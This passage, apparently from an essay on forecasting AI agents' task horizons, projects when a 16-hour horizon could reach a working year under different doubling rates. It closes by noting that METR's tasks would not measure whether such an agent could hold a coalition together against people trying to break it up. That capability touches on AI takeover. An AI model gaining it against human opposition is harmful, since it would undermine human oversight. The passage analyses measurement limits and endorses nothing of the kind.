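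None of the failures shows a permanent limit. A 16-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, after about seven doublings. Counting from May 2026, that would take until about September 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, or until mid-2030 if it doubled every seven. An agent with that horizon could complete half of the self-contained, well-specified software projects that would take a person a year. It might still be unable to hold a coalition together for a year against people trying to break it up, and METR's tasks would not measure whether it could.
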